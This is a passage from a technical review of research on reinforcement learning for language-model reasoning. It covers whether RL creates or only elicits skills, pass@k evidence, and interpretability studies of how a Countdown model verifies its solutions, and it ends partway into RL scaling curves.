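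task-advantage ratio = chance of success with this choice ÷ chance of success without it

RL makes the choice more common if the ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. The chance of success depends on what the model does at its other steps, so the same choice can have a high ratio in a good model and a low one in a poor model.

If the right choice has a clear advantage at every step of a problem throughout training, the number of updates needed to learn the task grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a problem twice as long takes about four times as many updates. Long multiplication probably meets this condition, since a wrong step nearly always makes the product wrong.

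In some problems, a single right choice gives the model almost no advantage. In a parity problem, the model sees a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to multiply a secret selection of them. A wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so choosing correctly whether to include one number helps only if all the other choices are right too. For a row of 20 numbers and a model that starts by choosing at random, the advantage is about one part in 524,000, and it halves with each number added to the row.

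The favourable result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that long problems give almost no signal at first, because Barzilai and colleagues leave out the failed attempts. They assume that the model tries each problem until it succeeds, and they count only the updates that follow. Suppose a model makes the right choice half the time at each of 45 steps, and half of its wrong choices do no harm. It would succeed about once in 420,000 attempts. The right steps have an advantage, but a real run would almost never sample a success from which the model could learn it.

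A poor base model can also get stuck when rewards are plentiful. Barzilai and colleagues show this with a tiny example. The input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to write two digits. Writing 1 then 1 is always correct, writing 2 then 2 is correct only when the input is 1, and everything else is wrong. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p) ÷ 2.

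With p = 0.2, these chances are 20% and 40%, so RL teaches the model to write 2. It ends up writing 2 and 2 every time, which is right half the time. With p = 0.5, the chances are 50% and 25%, and the model learns the perfect solution. The outcome changes at p = 1/3.

More training wouldn't end a plateau of this kind, because each update makes the model less likely to produce the better solution. The format-only shortcut in Countdown may work in a similar way. Writing a chain of thought increases the reward only if the model reasons well enough to reach the target, and a weak model can get about as much reward by guessing an expression in the right format.

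## Does the training create a skill or bring out one the model already had?

Researchers disagree about whether RL creates skills or only elicits them, that is, brings out abilities the model already had but did not show. They disagree because a model that never solves a problem before RL and nearly always solves it afterwards seems to have learned something new, yet RL reinforces only what the model itself writes.

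### More attempts for the original model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that RL brings out skills a model already has in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that if RL gives a model new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts. They compared Llama and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with their RL-trained versions on six sets of maths problems, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. They also tested other models on programming and on maths problems with images.

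The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 maths problems and tested checkpoints on 821 others from the same collection:

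| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell. Runs with five other RL algorithms ended with a pass@256 of 67% to 70%, about the same as the base model's.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, and all of them were among those 23.

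Finally, they measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found them about as likely as its own typical answers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test covered only two problems and the measure averages over all the tokens in an answer. If the base model gave one decisive token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.1%, the measure would change by less than 1%, even though the model would almost never write that answer.

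In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) extended the argument by counting the questions gained and lost in training. A question counts as gained if the trained model solved it at least once and the original model never did, and as lost if the reverse is true. Both models had the same number of attempts at each question, usually 4,096 or 8,192 for maths and 1,024 or more for most others.

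| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes must be luck. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a test of 8,192 attempts will include a solution 63% of the time. Two tests of the same unchanged model would give different results for such a question 46% of the time. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a result like 48 gains and 175 losses.

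ProRL started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on answers from its larger R1 model, so it may have had less to gain from RL than a base model would.

On two Reasoning Gym tasks, RL raised first-attempt accuracy but did not increase the share of problems solved when the model had many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL version solved 96% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, RL raised first-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model solved only 30% of the problems, compared with 40% for the original model.

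### What a run of failures can prove

A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so any model could in principle write any solution. One correct answer is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, but we can't rule out that ability however many times it fails. Wu and colleagues therefore define what a model can solve relative to a fixed number of attempts.

The most that failures can do is put a limit on the success rate. If a model fails k independent attempts at a problem, the highest success rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is

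p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

which is roughly 3 ÷ k.

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

A model that fails a problem 32 times may still learn from it easily through RL. At a success rate of 8.9%, more than half of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one correct answer.

Training also draws many more samples than most tests do. A run with 512 rollouts per update and 1,000 updates produces 512,000 rollouts. If 0.1% of them were correct from the start, training would have about 500 successes to reinforce. Yet a test with 1,024 attempts at a problem with that success rate would have a 36% chance of producing no correct answers.

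Testing many problems of the same kind puts a tighter limit on the model's success rate, but only on the average across problems. If a model fails all 32 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, its average success rate is probably below 0.01%, but its rate on a few of them could still be much higher.

Successes can also be misleading, because a model can guess. Countdown with three numbers has at most 108 possible expressions, so picking them at random would solve at least 91% of the problems within 256 attempts. A high pass@256 is therefore almost no evidence of skill on that task, but it is stronger evidence in long multiplication, where a guess is far less likely to be right.

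To rule out guessing, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of the 25 such problems in GSM8K, at least one answer had sound reasoning. The same was true for five out of six in AIME, after they set aside one unclear case.

A base model can also solve a problem but fail because it writes the answer in a format the verifier can't read. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no example answers to copy, so format problems may have lowered those models' scores, which makes it more impressive that they caught up.

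Format is a serious problem for the opposite claim, that RL created a skill. Suppose a base model reasons correctly in 5% of its answers but uses the required format in only 1% of them. Its measured success rate would be about 0.05%, and the chance of seeing even one success in 1,024 attempts would be only about 40%. RL could then greatly raise the score just by teaching the format. Researchers can check for this by teaching the base model the format before they compare it with the trained one.

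### How a rare solution becomes the usual one

A model that scores no better than chance on a task can still have learned how to solve it. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained small transformers from scratch to multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, so the answer was also +1 or −1. In the main experiment, 25% of the training examples worked through the product one number at a time, and the rest gave only the answer.

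The model learned the worked solutions easily. It couldn't learn to give the answer directly, because that requires combining all 50 numbers in one step, so it guessed. After this first stage of training, it imitated the mixture it had seen, so with random sampling it wrote a correct worked solution 25% of the time and guessed otherwise, for a total accuracy of 25% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%.

At temperature 0, where the model always outputs the most likely token, its accuracy stayed at 50% even after more than ten million examples. A worked solution begins with the first number, and half of guessed answers consist of that number alone. After writing it, the model either stops or continues. With 25% worked examples, it continues with a probability of only 40%, so at temperature 0 it always stops.

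The researchers then switched to GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer. Accuracy at temperature 0 began to rise immediately and soon reached 100%.

To explain this, they analysed a simpler method in which the model repeatedly trains on its own correct answers. If worked solutions make up a share p of all answers and are always right, while guesses are right half the time, the share of worked solutions after one round is

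p ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ 2) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

The share of worked solutions rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and then 73% over three rounds, because each round doubles the ratio of worked solutions to guesses. Once the share passes one third, the model is more likely to continue than to stop, and it solves every problem even at temperature 0. At this rate, a share of 1% would pass one third after six rounds, and a share of one in a million would pass it after 19.

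This fast growth can't start until the model samples a worked solution. If one rollout in a million contains one, the first would take about 2,000 updates on average to appear, at 512 rollouts per update.

Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained GPT-2 models from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers, again with working included in 25% of the examples. Accuracy at temperature 0 could jump from about 0% to 100% after the switch to RL. If the model wrote correct working in a quarter of its random samples, as it did in the first task, its pass@8 was already 90% when its temperature-0 accuracy was zero.

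These are clear cases of elicitation, because the researchers had put complete solutions in the training text. How well RL worked also depended on what the model had learned from that text, much as Llama's gains depended on priming. In the task with 50 numbers, when RL began too early, answers became longer but the model didn't always learn to solve the problems. These experiments don't show what RL can do when the model knows only the separate steps.

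### New answers

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what "new" means. It could mean that the model correctly answers a problem it had failed in every earlier attempt. It could mean that the model combines steps it already knew in a way it had practically never managed before. Or it could mean that the model learns a basic operation it couldn't do at all, as when a model that can only add learns to multiply single digits.

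After RL, models sometimes solve questions they did not solve before, though this is rare on the usual benchmarks. The 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained are only 2% of those it solved. But these benchmarks often leave little room for gains. Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500 before RL, and its training text probably included many of the problems.

A new answer is also weak evidence of a new skill. The model may have had a small chance of finding it all along.

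### New combinations

To find out whether RL can create new combinations of steps, researchers need to know which steps the model has learned and which combinations it has seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore trained their own models from scratch in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Each model had 100 million weights and learned from 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers counted a solution as correct only if both the intermediate steps and the final answer were right.

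They then used GRPO on problems from four different ranges of difficulty. The results depended on what the model could do before:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the model practised on.
- On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model sometimes solved within 128 attempts, practice in that same range raised pass@128.
- On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved, practice on 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128.

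The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a model's abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. This fits the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose models had probably seen plenty of similar maths and code before RL.

The result on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the best evidence here of new combinations in arithmetic, because neither stage of training included problems that long. But the model already knew how to chain up to ten operations, so it extended a familiar method rather than finding a different one.

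*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* also taught a model the separate steps before RL, but used text instead of arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first memorised 25 functions with meaningless names, such as one that puts marks around every letter and one that removes repeated letters. In RL, the model had to predict functions' outputs without seeing their definitions. The tests used functions that didn't appear in the RL problems.

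A model trained with reinforcement learning on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them, but almost 0% on chains of three or more functions. Reinforcement learning on chains of two raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same two-function problems improved accuracy on longer chains only slightly.

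With more attempts, the original model caught up with the trained model on the easy problems but not on the hard ones. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could therefore hide a real gain from training.

Elicitation is still a possible explanation. The original model already solved 5% of the three-function problems, perhaps partly because some functions leave some words unchanged. It had also surely seen nested functions in ordinary code. RL may have taught it to apply a familiar method, working from the inside outwards, to functions it had only recently memorised.

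The type of practice also matters. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. In their theoretical task, a one-layer model sees the links of two separate chains in scrambled order and has to find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The model starts with a slight preference for moving forwards along a chain and is rewarded only for reaching the correct end.

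The model provably learns to follow the chain step by step if enough of the training problems start near the end. The time this takes grows with the square of the chain's length, but it grows exponentially if every problem starts far from the end. Rewards are still common in that case, because a model that wanders between the chains reaches the correct end about half the time. Learning is slow because slightly better steps barely change the model's reward.

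In an experiment with systems of arithmetic equations, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three sets of problems and tested it on difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy on difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on problems up to difficulty 10 did much better than the one trained only on the hardest problems, but training only on very simple problems failed. The successful model may have learned to combine steps over longer distances, but a general-purpose model like Qwen had probably solved systems of equations before this training.

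Park and colleagues' model learned Countdown patterns that were missing from its RL problems. It already wrote these patterns occasionally before RL, so RL probably made it produce them reliably.

The HAS programming problems are better evidence that RL can build a combination. The original model never wrote a perfect program in testing, so training had to begin with partial credit. RL therefore seems to have done more than strengthen complete solutions that the model already wrote occasionally.

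Overall, there is good evidence that RL can make a model reliable at combinations it almost never got right before, including some longer than any it had practised. Whether to call this a new skill is partly a choice of words, since no test can show that the original model had no chance of producing them. (The next section covers what changes inside the network.)

### New basic operations

These experiments give little support to the idea that RL teaches basic operations. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model lacks some basic skills, using invented biographies instead of arithmetic. The two basic skills were recalling memorised facts and finding facts in the prompt. A question that combines them might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has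 to recall the rest.

A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights learned both skills separately through SFT, then practised questions that combined them through RL. It improved greatly, even on questions with types of relationship it had not practised. Models that had not learned both skills before RL didn't generalise well at all levels of the test. But the model with both skills already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly before RL, so RL had many correct answers to reinforce.

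Zhang and colleagues found a similar requirement in word problems. They taught models long calculations in one kind of story, such as one about animals in a zoo, but included only the simplest two-operation problems in another kind. RL then used both kinds equally. If the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill did not carry over to it during RL. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the second kind of story. One per cent is still a lot of text, about 100 million tokens out of 10 billion.

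When a model lacks a necessary step, training on outside examples can supply it. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had a higher pass@k than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Wu and colleagues compared SFT and RL from the same starting model on the same problems. RL reduced the total number of problems solved within 256 attempts on four of six benchmarks, while SFT reduced it on none.

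Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL) in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found maths problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then trained it with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. We can't credit RL alone with this gain, because the teacher's solutions may have contained steps the models were missing.

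None of this proves that RL can't teach a basic operation. The product of two single digits has only 37 possible values. A model that guessed 7 × 8 at random from these would be right once in 37 attempts on average, and about 20% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct answer. RL on single-digit problems could therefore probably teach a model the multiplication table by trial and error. But a five-digit multiplication needs 25 such products, and a model that guessed them all would almost never receive a reward.

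## What changes inside the network?

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone how much of a skill it had before RL, because even hundreds of failures don't prove that the skill was missing. They can also examine the network itself. For Countdown, they have studied in detail one small ability, recognising that an attempt has reached the target.

### Attention heads, probes and ablation

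A language model processes text in layers, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 of them. For each token, the network computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and the network predicts the next token from the final version.

Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head might put 60% of its attention on one number in the prompt and spread the rest over other tokens. It then adds information from each token to the hidden state in those proportions. Neurons work on one token at a time. An active neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the hidden state, which can make particular words more likely.

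A linear probe tests whether a model's hidden states contain a particular piece of information. Researchers collect hidden states from cases they can label, such as right and wrong attempts, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers in each hidden state to predict its label. If the sum also predicts the labels of new examples, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a part of the network matters. Researchers switch the part off, for example by setting its output to zero, and see how the model's answers change.

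### How a Countdown model recognises a solution

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on three- and four-number Countdown with the code from *TinyZero*. By the end of training, the model wrote all its solutions in the same form. With a target of 28, it listed its attempts in turn, marked each wrong one "(not 28)" and ended with 40 × 14 ÷ 20, which it marked "(this works)". Loss of variety is usually a drawback of RL, but here it helped the researchers, because they knew to look just before the model writes "this" or "not".

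The first test checked which words the hidden state would produce if the network stopped at an earlier layer. In the last few layers, the top words after a correct attempt included "SUCCESS", "yes" and "bingo". After a wrong attempt, they included "not" and Chinese words for "does not conform" and "incompatible".

Next, they trained a probe for each layer on 327,680 examples, using the hidden states from the point where the model had written the result of an attempt but not yet the opening bracket. On 512 new examples, accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. So the hidden state shows whether an attempt succeeded before the model writes a verdict. This may be how Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model could stop writing remarks such as "too high" and still recognise a solution.

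A probe also defines a direction in the hidden state, with "solved" at one end and "unsolved" at the other. In each layer, Lee and colleagues picked the 50 neurons whose patterns were most similar to the "solved" end and the 50 most similar to the "unsolved" end. Many of these neurons in the second half of the network make the model more likely to output words such as "correct" or "failed".

Switching off the "solved" neurons lowered the probability of "this" after a correct attempt from 98% to between 51% and 70% (the paper gives several figures), but "this" was still the most likely word. Other parts of the network must therefore contribute to the prediction.

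Switching off both groups of neurons disrupted verification more than switching off the "solved" ones alone. The "unsolved" neurons should be inactive after a correct attempt, but inactive neurons in this network still have slightly negative outputs. They therefore subtract the pattern for "wrong", which has much the same effect as adding the pattern for "right".

### Three heads in layer 17

To judge an attempt, the model needs the target, which is in the prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when an attempt was correct. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 did, all but one in the first 22 layers. They then ranked these heads by how strongly their weights should activate the "solved" neurons, and switched them off one by one until verification failed. It failed after they had switched off three heads, all in layer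 17.

The test used 300 problems that the model had originally solved and marked as solved. The model wrote 100 tokens for each, and the researchers switched off the chosen heads whenever it was about to mark an attempt as right or wrong. They counted an intervention as successful if the model found the solution but did not mark it as solved. The success rate was "near perfect" whether they switched off all 33 heads or only the three. The model marked correct attempts as wrong and kept searching. Most of the "solved" neurons that the researchers examined also became much less active, which supports the idea that these heads help to activate them.

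Lee and colleagues claim to have found a necessary component of verification, but not the full circuit. Other ways of ranking the heads also produced sets that disable verification when turned off, and most of these have 8 to 17 heads, so the number three depends partly on the ranking method. Head 14 of layer 17 appears in every set, but two of the sets leave out one of the other two heads from the original three.

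The main test counts only what happens to correct solutions, so a model that wrote "not" after every attempt would get a perfect score. Most attempts in a search are wrong, so the model may write "not" by default when it lacks information about the target. The three heads may therefore only supply the target, while other parts of the network compare it with the result.

Countdown also makes verification unusually easy, since the model only has to compare its result with a number in the prompt. A multiplication prompt doesn't contain the product. Lee and colleagues suspect that similar parts of the hidden state matter when a model has to check an answer from its own knowledge, but they didn't test this.

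### Verification before RL and in a larger model

To test whether RL had created this mechanism, Lee and colleagues gave the base model five worked examples in the prompt, which enabled it to solve problems in the same format. As before, switching off the 33 heads made the model reject nearly all its correct solutions, although it sometimes accepted them later. Switching off only the three heads had less effect. The researchers suggest that RL strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

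The first part of this explanation is well supported, because the same 33 heads matter in both models. The second part is less certain. The researchers chose the three heads by analysing the trained model, so these heads would probably work best there anyway. A different small set might control verification in the base model.

They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model trained to imitate the larger R1's answers. It had similar neurons, but verification was much harder to disable. Even with 351 of its 1,920 heads (18%) switched off, the model usually rejected a correct solution only briefly before correcting itself: "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." When the researchers switched off only heads that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target, the model rejected its solution for good in 0.4% of cases and temporarily in 25%. The 14B model probably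 has several ways to check a result. Switching off 18% of its heads could also disturb much more than verification.

### A signal of success that doesn't improve the search

Researchers can also steer a model by pushing its hidden state in the direction found by a probe. When Lee and colleagues pushed it towards "solved", the model accepted wrong answers. In one example, with a target of 46, it calculated 87 − 38 + 3 = 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" Lee and colleagues show only a few such examples, but these suggest that the direction can influence the model's verdict.

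Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested whether steering could help a model find the right answer. They used a harder version of Countdown, with six numbers and targets from 100 to 999, in which a solution may leave numbers out. They trained a model with 3 million parameters from scratch to imitate written searches, including steps that return to an earlier position.

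The researchers labelled points in each search by whether the target was still reachable without going back, and by whether the final answer would be correct. At least one of their examples is wrong. They describe 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for a target of 425, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. The error may be in the illustration rather than the data, and it wouldn't affect the labels for final answers.

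Early in the search, probes predicted whether it would succeed better than chance, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful search above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Steering didn't help reliably. Nwadike and colleagues tried steering along directions taken from probes, from the average difference between successful and failed searches, and from direct training to make correct answers more likely. In the main comparison of attention heads, the best result on 256 problems corrected five answers and made three correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Steering all 22 attention heads with the probe directions corrected three answers and spoiled seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

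This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' findings. A push towards "solved" can change how a model judges an attempt, but it doesn't tell the model which numbers to combine. Nwadike and colleagues' model was also about a thousand times smaller and learned by imitation, so RL might produce directions that are more useful for steering. (A later section covers probes for reward hacking.)

### Where RL changes the weights

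Researchers can compare all the weights before and after training instead of looking for a particular skill. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for published models trained mostly on maths and code. Between 36% and 92% of the stored weights were unchanged after RL, compared with between 0.6% and 19% after SFT.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
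| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on maths and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO on maths | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO on maths | 68.3% |

Many of these weights appear unchanged only because of rounding. The models store weights in bfloat16, a low-precision format. The next number the format can store after 1 is about 1.008, so a weight of 1 that grows by 0.001 is still stored as 1. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged did change.

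Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in five models that had started from the same weights but trained on different data with different RL methods. In the layer they examined most closely, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The pattern appeared early in a run and persisted as more weights changed.

To test whether the starting model caused the pattern, the researchers rewrote parts of it to compute the same function with different weights. The usual overlap disappeared, which is good evidence that the starting weights strongly influence where RL makes visible changes. It also means the location of a change is a poor guide to what the model learned, since training on maths and on code affects many of the same weights.

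Zhu and colleagues found that RL updates mostly fall outside the weights tied to the directions in which each weight matrix amplifies its input most. Training only the weights tied to those directions worked badly, while training small weights outside that group closely followed an ordinary RL run.

*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema et al., 2025) compared GRPO and SFT by training OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems with each method and examining 20 checkpoints per method. Both methods changed the query and key weights most. These weights determine how attention heads distribute their attention across tokens. GRPO made smaller changes overall, and the model's predictions moved away from those of the original model more slowly than with SFT.

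Both RL and SFT changed the query and key weights most, so this pattern isn't specific to RL. When Rajani and colleagues restricted SFT to those weights, the model's scores stayed the same or fell. Even combined with Lee and colleagues' three heads, these results don't establish that RL mainly redirects attention.

The learning rate also makes the two methods hard to compare. Rajani and colleagues used a rate about 50 times higher for SFT because each method worked best at a different rate. A similar difference may explain part of the contrast in Zhu and colleagues' table, especially since a higher rate makes more changes large enough to survive rounding. Small changes don't prove that a skill already existed, because small changes to many weights can have a large effect on the answers.

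### New features or rearranged ones?

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each hidden state into a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers try to work out what each feature means from the text that activates it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used this method to follow Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 58 steps of GRPO on competition maths. Of the 24,576 features in the dictionary, 13 had scores that rose from near zero to clearly positive. One was active on the phrase that introduces a final answer, another on "we can write" before a new equation, and another on the first words of steps such as "Determine the angles". The researchers conclude that RL built reasoning behaviours that the base model lacked.

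The measurements do not fully support this conclusion. The score compares a feature's activity on words associated with reasoning with its activity on other words, so a feature that is equally active on both can also score close to zero. The researchers also built their dictionary from the final model, so it describes that model well but is less suited to showing how the base model represented the same things. If they measured each checkpoint on its own answers, a feature's score could rise just because the model used a phrase more often. Running an early checkpoint on text written by the final model would help rule this out.

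The training set that produced more new features improved benchmark scores less. Training on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts produced 35 features that rose only with that training set, and the average score on five benchmarks increased from 30.9 to 31.9. Training on problems it had solved in some of its eight attempts produced four such features, and the average score rose to 38.1.

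In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about new features. They trained three small models to play noughts and crosses with GRPO. Their best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, eventually chose an optimal move in up to 74–76% of positions. They then probed its hidden states before and after training to test what information about the board they contained. The scores below are on the same scale as AUROC.

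| Information about the board | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How far the game has progressed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patterns in rows, columns and diagonals | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Strategic situation, such as a need to block | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The probes extracted this information about as well before RL as after it, but the hidden states had changed in other ways. In a middle layer, they had varied from board to board mostly with whose turn it was, and after RL they varied mostly with how far the game had progressed. Nagar and Tan conclude that RL changes which features dominate without adding or removing such information.

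The most visible change was in a different part of the network from where the model chose its move. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the hidden state from one board into the model's calculation for the other, just before it answered. When they did this near the end of the network, the model chose the first board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. Copying in three earlier layers had no effect. A large change in the hidden state may therefore not explain an improvement in performance.

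### Why the studies disagree

Differences in measurement probably explain much of the disagreement. A probe can find information even if it is faint and the model never uses it, whereas the feature score depends on how active a feature is on particular words. RL could therefore make a feature much more active while a probe finds the same information as before, so both results could be true of one model. The probes also covered only properties that Nagar and Tan had chosen in advance, so they could have missed a new feature of another kind.

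Nagar and Tan probed the model at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Probes there would miss many of the 13 features, which are about how to write a mathematical solution, and Lee and colleagues' verification signal, which appears only after an attempt.

The spacing of checkpoints is a weaker explanation. Nagar and Tan saved a checkpoint every 300 steps, so they could have missed a feature that appeared only briefly. But they compared the original model with the final one, so a lasting change in the information they tested should still have been visible. The study of the 13 features had checkpoints every two steps, but none from before training. Two steps are unlikely to have created the features, so the choice of dictionary and score is a bigger concern than the missing checkpoint.

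The best-supported account for Countdown is that the base model already had much of the machinery for recognising a solution, and RL made it use this machinery more effectively. The model could also have learned new combinations of skills, since a model can get better at searching while checking its results in much the same way. Lee and colleagues compared only the base model with the trained one, so their results don't show when the three heads became important. Repeating the ablation at every checkpoint would show whether the heads become important before accuracy starts to rise.

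## Do the results hold for larger models and other tasks?

Verification was much easier to disable in a 3B Countdown model than in a 14B reasoning model. Most of the experiments so far used models with 7 billion weights or fewer, so other findings may change with size too.

A result from a small arithmetic experiment could carry over in several ways. Take the plateaus in long multiplication:

- A larger model might also stall when its training problems have wide gaps in difficulty.
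- A model might also stall when it learns something else, such as programming.
- A model that has learned to multiply might become better at programming.

We need separate evidence for whether other tasks show the same learning patterns, whether practising one task helps with another, and whether larger models learn in the same way. Plateaus occur in both multiplication and programming, but that doesn't show that practising one helps with the other. And if training on puzzles makes a 1.5B model better at competition maths, we still don't know how a 70B model would learn the puzzles.

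### The same training text, but a different winner

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training text contained. It included general mathematics and up to three large collections of solved problems. The solutions are in Python in TinyGSM, in a different style of code in OpenMathInstruct1, and in ordinary language in OpenMathInstruct2. Each collection has recognisable features, so the researchers could tell which one an answer imitated.

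They then used PPO to train the models on GSM8K word problems, with a reward for correct answers. The 150M model soon wrote almost only TinyGSM-style code, and its accuracy rose most during this change. A 1B model trained on the same text came to write its solutions in ordinary language instead.

A single format took over at both sizes, but it was a different format at 1B, so the small model's results would have given the wrong prediction. Measuring the 1B model before RL wouldn't have helped either. Ordinary language won, even though it was initially the model's rarest format and less accurate than the TinyGSM style. Under the theory of reasoning styles described earlier, which assumes that success rates stay fixed, ordinary language should have lost. Presumably the larger model became better at solving problems in ordinary language during RL.

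The outcome also depended on details of the training text. One 150M model, whose text included four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, began RL with 62% of its answers in that style and 28% in TinyGSM's, then switched to TinyGSM's. Another, with eight copies, began with similar shares, but it ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's style. Its accuracy fell, because in both models the TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate. Results from one small model can therefore fail to hold even for another of the same size.

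Zhao and colleagues tested only two model sizes, so we don't know at what size between them the preferred format changes, or whether it changes again in larger models. Small experiments may be better at predicting that RL will narrow a model's answers than at predicting what it will narrow them to.

Some of the Countdown results also changed with size, such as the penalty for right-heavy expressions, which was clear only in the 1.5B model.

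### What a training curve can predict

Developers would like to know how a long RL run will end before they pay for it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run and used it to predict the rest:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

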